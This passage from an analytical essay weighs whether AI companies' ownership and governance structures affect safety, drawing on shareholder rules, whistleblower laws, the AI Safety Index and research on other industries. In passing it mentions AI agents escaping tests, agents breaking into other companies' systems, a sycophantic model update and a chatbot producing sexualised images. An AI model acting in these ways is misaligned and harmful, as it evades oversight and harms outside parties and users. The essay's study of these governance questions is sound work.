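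Reuters also reported that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious with chatbots and complained that safety restrictions had made the bots boring. In January 2026 it reported that, according to documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico, he had approved minors' access to AI companions despite warnings from safety staff that the companions could engage in sexual talk. Meta said the state had chosen its evidence selectively. Nobody has shown that Zuckerberg read or approved the 200-page standards. But his staff would have known what he wanted, and a reviewer who expects the owner to side with the product team has little reason to object.

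### The delay of a Muse model

In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed the launch of one of its Muse models, the successors to Llama, over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat, an Indian news service, reported his remarks on 15 September, three days after Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Zuckerberg implied that such a slowdown was unnecessary.

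Concentrated control makes it easier to stop an unsafe model. If Zuckerberg concludes that a model is unsafe, he can stop it that day without a board vote, and shareholders cannot remove him if the delay reduces Meta's sales or share price. An owner who also runs the company is much harder to overrule than OpenAI's directors were in 2023.

The delay is weaker evidence about what Zuckerberg would do under pressure. He described it himself while arguing that companies could be trusted to manage without a common slowdown, so he had a reason to mention it. A security flaw in a new model could also have hurt Meta directly, unlike a chatbot that kept teenagers talking longer. He may have become more careful after a summer of incidents at other companies. But nothing inside Meta obliges him to delay the next model, and he could have ended this delay early if he had changed his mind.

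### Shareholders' suits and proposals

Meta's shareholders can put a proposal to a vote, but Zuckerberg can defeat it even if every other shareholder supports it. The vote can still embarrass managers by showing how many other shareholders disagree with them.

SpaceX's shareholders will struggle even to submit a proposal. They must hold 3 per cent of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, for at least six months, and ask holders of at least 67 per cent of the voting power for support. Shareholders other than Musk have less than 18 per cent of the voting power combined, so nobody can meet the second condition without asking him.

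Shareholders need the same 3 per cent stake to bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, far more than the $2 million of stock Anthropic's shareholders need to sue over its public purpose. Even a SpaceX investor with $53 billion of stock would have to prove that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Carelessly releasing a dangerous product would not meet that standard.

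SpaceX's rules also ban class actions and jury trials. They send most disputes to a Texas business court, with arbitration as a fallback if another court refuses to transfer a case there. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) describes the rules as a layered system. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), investors complained that mandatory arbitration would protect the company from "the deterrents of sound judicial review". SpaceX admits that courts might refuse to enforce parts of the rules. Unless they do, a case may cost small investors more than they could win.

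*Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX* reported that Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks Musk has gone much further than earlier technology founders in removing shareholders' means of challenging them. The comparison with Meta supports her, because Zuckerberg had to face a trial in a derivative suit over users' privacy. He and other current and former Meta leaders settled the suit in 2025 for $190 million. The plaintiffs had asked for $8 billion, and the settlement did not affect Zuckerberg's votes.

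These suits protect the company's money. A shareholder could complain that the Grok scandal led to fines, but would have a weak claim if the scandal had only brought in more users.

### Whistleblowers, auditors and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, during the Grok scandal. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a serious danger. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also let those employees report anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

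The exception is useful in a company where the chief executive is also the chairman. But the other directors who receive the report owe their seats largely to him. The route to the attorney general therefore matters more, because an employee can use it even if the owner doesn't agree that there is a problem.

The law protects only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and it concerns catastrophes, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The images on X that undressed women and children would not have counted, so an employee who reported them would have had to rely on California's general protection for people who report suspected crimes. The new law might also have covered very few employees at xAI, given its tiny safety team.

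Illinois adopted an audit law for AI developers in 2026. An auditor can compare a company's written safety rules with what its staff did, even if no employee dares to complain, and could have noticed that X's safety teams did not know whom to call at xAI. How much an audit helps with a company like SpaceX or Meta depends on whether the auditor can see internal messages, who reads the findings, and whether a regulator acts on them. Zuckerberg and Musk can ignore an auditor's advice more easily than an executive who risks dismissal.

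Meta and xAI were also among the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, alongside Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

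A board committee would give directors their own source of information about safety, which they might otherwise hear about only from the chief executive. If the outside auditor reported directly to the committee, Musk or Zuckerberg would find it harder to claim that nobody had warned the company. But both men can choose and replace the directors who sit on such a committee. A director who tried to block a release could lose the seat at the next election, and it would be legal for either man to break the accord.

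## What studies across companies and industries show about safety outcomes

xAI, which Musk controls alone, has a worse public safety record than Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the board. It is tempting to credit the trust. But the two companies also have different founders, staff and products, and any of these could explain why Grok undressed strangers and Claude did not. Ratings of AI companies give a wider comparison, and older industries offer something AI lacks, which is a count of injuries and deaths.

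### Why a few companies make a poor experiment

AI companies choose their own governance structures, so companies with different structures may also differ in other ways that affect safety. Anthropic's founders, for example, set up a trust because they already worried about safety, and they would probably have tested their models with some care without one. Medical trials avoid this problem by assigning patients to treatments at random, so that the groups are alike in other ways.

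Governance structures also change at the same time as other things that could affect safety. Within months of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the company had a record fundraise, new directors and much more capable models. If its models misbehaved more often in 2026, the restructuring would be only one possible cause.

Safety failures are hard to count as well, because companies find most of them in their own tests and choose what to publish. For example, one company's agents might escape from tests 20 times in a year, and the company might notice 18 of the escapes. A competitor's agents might escape 60 times, and the competitor might notice only six. If both companies publish every escape they notice, the competitor will look safer even though its agents escaped three times as often.

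Prevented harms usually leave no public trace. Millions of people could see the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, but if testers had stopped its release, only OpenAI's staff would have known. A board that prevents one accident a year may therefore have the same public record as one that prevents none.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The best-known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, published in July, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six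 domains.

One of the four governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. The other three are whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is, and how the company has treated whistleblowers. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so nobody outside the panel can tell how much a trust or a foundation added to a grade.

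The table compares the overall grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The three domain grades on the right are from July 2026.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Governance | Risk assessment | Current harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C | C+ | C |
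| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C- | C+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, in an edition with two new indicators and a new panel member. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much too large to dismiss.

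### Whether legal form predicts the grade

Of the nine companies ranked, only Anthropic and OpenAI have a trust or foundation that chooses most of the board, and they came first and second. If the ranking were random, a given pair would have a 1 in 36 chance of taking the top two places. The result is weaker evidence for an effect of board structure than it would be if the two companies were unrelated, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought its habits and worries with them.

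The theory that a lab's legal form affects safety fits Google DeepMind poorly. Google owns DeepMind outright and can overrule it on anything, yet DeepMind ranked a close third and tied with OpenAI on risk assessment and current harms. The theory also fits Meta and xAI poorly, since each company is controlled by one man but Meta scored twice as high as xAI.

The comparison is also partly circular, because the institute counts governance as part of safety. The Future of Life Institute's *2025年冬季全球AI安全指数报告* (2025), a Chinese site's copy of the December summary, lists Anthropic's public benefit corporation form among the company's strengths. If Anthropic abolished its trust and changed nothing else, its overall grade would probably fall even though its models would behave as before.

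Governance is one of six domains, and Anthropic's B in it is a full grade point above OpenAI's C, so it contributes about 0.17 of Anthropic's overall lead of 0.38. Without governance, the other five grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta. The order stays the same, so the circularity explains only part of Anthropic's lead. Some circularity remains in these averages because the safety frameworks domain has its own indicator for risk governance.

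The current harms domain comes closest to measuring outcomes. It covers models' performance on safety benchmarks and the harm companies' products have reportedly done, but also matters such as watermarking and military work. Across the nine companies, governance and current harms grades correlate fairly closely, at about 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. But some of the same experts may have graded both domains, and a reviewer who admires a company may grade it generously in both. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened. There are also clear exceptions to the correlation. Z.ai, for example, failed on governance but did better than Meta on current harms.

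Openness may explain the ranking better than structure does. The five companies that answered the institute's survey all ranked above the four that did not. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises a company's score directly, since survey participation is one of the indicators. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Because Mistral lets users download and modify its models, its objection has some merit for indicators that assume a company keeps control of its model. But the objection does not explain why Mistral has published no whistleblowing policy.

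A company can also improve its grade by writing more, even if it promises less. Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, yet the grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-. One reviewer thought that dropping the promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed.

One panel member, Sneha Revanur, founded and runs Encode, which campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, and her view of OpenAI may well be correct, but she was not a neutral judge of its governance.

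Security incidents in the summer of 2026 were an unplanned test of the AI Safety Index's grades. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the index about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment for the breadth of its tests and its use of outside testers. But it also noted that outsiders finished testing OpenAI's model only after staff had been using it widely inside the company, and it urged OpenAI to assess such risks earlier. This criticism was a better guide to what followed than the grade. Anthropic, the overall leader, disclosed break-ins of its own that month. Lower-ranked companies may have had fewer such incidents or may not have looked for them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly warned that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

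Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, and some now make caution depend on what competitors do. All four have also reversed earlier bans on military use. Their governance structures differ, involving a trust, a foundation, a parent company and a controlling shareholder respectively, but none of these prevented either change. Competition is the obvious explanation, because it affected all four companies.

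### Theories of mission drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that listed companies tend to abandon social commitments even when most of their shareholders would like to keep them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of AI law, builds on their theory.

Suppose a factory's shares are worth $100 while it avoids polluting a river, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. A woman with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She might gladly give up $1,000 to save the river if the decision were hers. But other people own millions of shares, so hers will almost certainly not decide the outcome, and she sells. The directors foresee this, so they start polluting first to keep the share price too high for a bidder. Many directors also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

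Hart and Zingales suggested defences such as charter rules, shares with unequal votes, and boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of these. *Amoral Drift* argues that the companies were guarding against traditional shareholders, few of whom could threaten a private AI company, when the danger came from "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers whom the company cannot do without and who own a share of its future profits. Ordinary suppliers want lasting customers, and employees on fixed salaries want steady jobs, so both have reasons to dislike big risks. A large stake in the profits gives them a reason to welcome such risks.

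This theory fits November 2023 very well. Shareholders' votes played no part in Altman's return. OpenAI's shares nearly tripled in value in the year to February 2024, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

The theory fits later events less well. Hundreds of OpenAI employees, many presumably with valuable shares, signed a petition in 2026 for a slower pace. Holden Karnofsky's account of rewriting Anthropic's safety policy describes no pressure from staff or suppliers. The theory is also hard to refute, because almost any commercial decision by a mission-led company can count as drift. To test it, researchers would need to check whether such companies change faster when employees and suppliers hold larger stakes. Fried and Reiter, who fear that mission guardians will do too much, face a similar problem because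 they have only two cases.

*Amoral Drift* notes that, according to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue the trustees of Anthropic's trust. It argues that shareholders might sue trustees whose excessive caution damaged the company, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let a profitable, dangerous model through. If that is still the arrangement, the legal pressure on trustees only discourages caution.

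One remedy *Amoral Drift* considers is tying employees' shares to safety. For example, an engineer could receive 1,000 shares after three years if there are no serious accidents and 500 if there are. *Amoral Drift* recommends that an outside body like Anthropic's trust decide what counts as an accident. It also warns that three years is too short if the danger is decades away. That objection looks weaker after 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems and the agents' developers found out within weeks or months. A more serious drawback is that employees would lose money by reporting an accident.

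The other remedy is cheap debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The conversion would reduce existing owners' share of the company, which would discourage them from pressing for the change. OpenAI agreed to almost the reverse in October 2024, allowing investors to convert their money into debt if it failed to become a more conventional business. *Amoral Drift* expresses doubt that private AI companies could find enough public-spirited lenders. Anthropic can now raise money from the public, but the investors who rushed to buy its shares in November 2026 did not ask for a penalty if it gave up its mission.

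### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, measured how financial pressure affects the safety of a company's workers. Financial analysts publish forecasts of a listed company's profits, and its share price can fall sharply if profits fall even slightly short. Caskey and Ozel reasoned that a company that exactly meets or barely beats the forecast has often strained to do so. They matched profits with injury records that US workplaces had sent to the federal safety regulator from 2002 to 2011. Their sample had 868 companies and 35,350 observations, each covering one workplace in one year.

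About one worker in 24 was hurt or fell ill at companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to OHS Insider's *new study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. After Caskey and Ozel accounted for other differences between companies and periods, the rate of injury and illness was still 5 to 15 per cent higher at companies that met or just beat forecasts.

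Companies whose profits landed just above the forecast had more injuries than companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably, which makes it less likely that poor finances alone caused the injuries. Injuries were also higher where companies had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where employees had heavier workloads. Nobody assigned the targets at random, so some hidden feature of these companies could still be responsible, but it would have to appear mainly when profits were just above the forecast.

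*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that the link between earnings pressure and worker injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In all three settings, companies had more to lose by neglecting safety.

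Other research links attention from investors to better safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies had lower injury rates when more analysts followed them. These companies also invested more in safety and more often included safety clauses in the chief executive's pay contract. The published version reports a stronger effect at companies with weak internal governance and in industries with few union members, which suggests that analysts partly made up for missing supervision. Managers also talked about safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts were listening.

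The two findings are compatible. Managers may have a reason to cut corners to meet a quarterly forecast, but they also have a reason not to if analysts ask about accidents. Analysts could ask because US employers had to record injuries. Analysts have no similar figures for AI companies, so going public could put these companies under pressure to meet forecasts with much less of the benefit of scrutiny.

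Pressure to meet targets probably affects safety at AI labs too. OpenAI's testers had about a week with GPT-4o before a fixed launch date, and a launch date can crowd out careful work just as an earnings target can. But the size of the effect in factories does not apply to AI labs. A factory injury hurts the company's own worker, happens often enough for researchers to count, and costs the employer money. An AI accident may be rare and very large, and may hurt people with no connection to the company. These differences would tend to make neglect more tempting, but nobody has measured by how much.

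In AI labs, researchers have bargaining power, though they have not always used it for safety. Courts have not yet settled how much AI companies must pay for the harm their models cause. Government contracts may even discourage safety, since in 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on the use of its models.

### Private equity and deaths in nursing homes

The best evidence that a change of owner can lead to more deaths comes from American nursing homes. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and a lot of debt, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within several years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied these firms' purchases of nursing homes, using the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

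Nursing homes owned by private equity admitted healthier patients, so simply comparing death rates would be misleading. Gupta and colleagues instead used the fact that people tend to choose a home near where they live. They compared patients who lived closer to a home owned by private equity with patients who lived closer to a different one. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a difference in their death rates should come from the homes. By this method, private equity ownership raised patients' mortality by 11 per cent, or about 20 more deaths per 1,000 patients if 180 would otherwise have died. The homes also employed fewer nurses and complied less well with care standards, which helps to explain the result.

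However, Sean Huang and John Bowblis used a similar method on for-profit nursing homes in Ohio in 2019 and found no significant fall in the quality of care for long-term residents under private equity. Gupta and colleagues looked at short-stay patients, who had often just been in hospital and may be more affected by a missing nurse. Private equity may therefore harm only some patients.

This research shows that owners can affect safety even in an industry with inspectors and detailed rules. It is most relevant to AI companies whose owner has complete control, such as Google DeepMind and xAI. It applies less to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose outside investors cannot replace the board or order staff cuts. Private equity firms also tend to cut the costs of existing services, whereas AI investors have mostly funded very fast growth. Growth brings different dangers, and a well-funded company can rush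 its tests as easily as a poorly funded one.

The method would also be hard to copy for AI labs, because people don't choose between Claude and ChatGPT based on where they live, and no public records show what happens to them over the next 90 days.

### Companies owned by foundations

In Europe, charitable foundations control a number of large companies, including Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. These structures are similar to OpenAI's but older. American researchers have had few such companies to study since the 1970s. According to *Amoral Drift*, existing studies find that these companies are relatively profitable, and scholars think the companies are better able to resist short-term pressure and keep to the foundation's purpose.

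Two of the findings bear directly on AI. Separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to help keep profit from becoming the dominant goal. Companies also do better when the foundation's directors see themselves as "virtual owners" and take an owner's interest in how the business is run. OpenAI has little separation because its two boards have almost the same members. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but they serve only one-year terms and several have left, so they may never feel like owners. *Amoral Drift* raised this concern when only two trustees had left.

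The evidence on survival and profit at foundation-owned companies is encouraging, which counters the claim that this structure must ruin a business. But it includes almost nothing about safety. A foundation that has owned a brewery or a drug company for decades also rarely has to choose between its mission and raising tens of billions of dollars within a year, as an AI lab might.

### Data for a better test

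Researchers could learn much more if AI companies kept a few records in the same format and let outsiders check them. Three would be especially useful: the computing power that safety teams asked for and received, the objections that managers overruled, and the time testers had with each model before release.

Testing time is the simplest measure. If a company cuts the time testers get with each new model from 30 days to 10 after investors gain more power over the board, and competitors still allow 30, the change of control is a likely cause. If competitors have all fallen to 10 as well, competition is more likely. Researchers could make this comparison around several known events, such as SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026, the April appointment that created what Anthropic called a majority chosen by its trust, and Anthropic's listing in November. They would have to allow for each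 model's capability, because stronger models need more testing, and count from the day testers received the version that was released.

A share of computing power, such as Anthropic's 6 per cent of research computing, is not enough. Companies would also need to record requests and refusals to show whether safety teams got the computing power they asked for. They would need a common definition of safety work too, because otherwise a company could meet its target by widening the definition, as OpenAI did with its promise of 20 per cent.

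Records of overruled objections would come closest to showing who has authority. Staff would have to record each objection, who made the decision and why, before anyone knew how the release turned out. The records should include vague doubts, since the testers who distrusted the GPT-4o update could say only that something felt slightly off. After a few years, researchers could compare releases that went ahead over an objection with releases that nobody opposed. If the contested releases caused no more trouble than the others, managers may have been right to overrule their staff.

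The sample would still be small. Five companies with ten significant releases each a year would produce 150 cases in three years, compared with 35,350 observations in the study of workplace injuries. That could be enough to detect a large effect of ownership on testing time, but probably not on disasters, because they are so rare.

Companies have an obvious reason not to disclose a list of overruled safety warnings, because anyone suing them could use it. They could instead give the records to an auditor who published only totals, or release them after a delay. Neither Illinois's audit law nor OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors are known to require a company to count how often it overruled its own safety staff.
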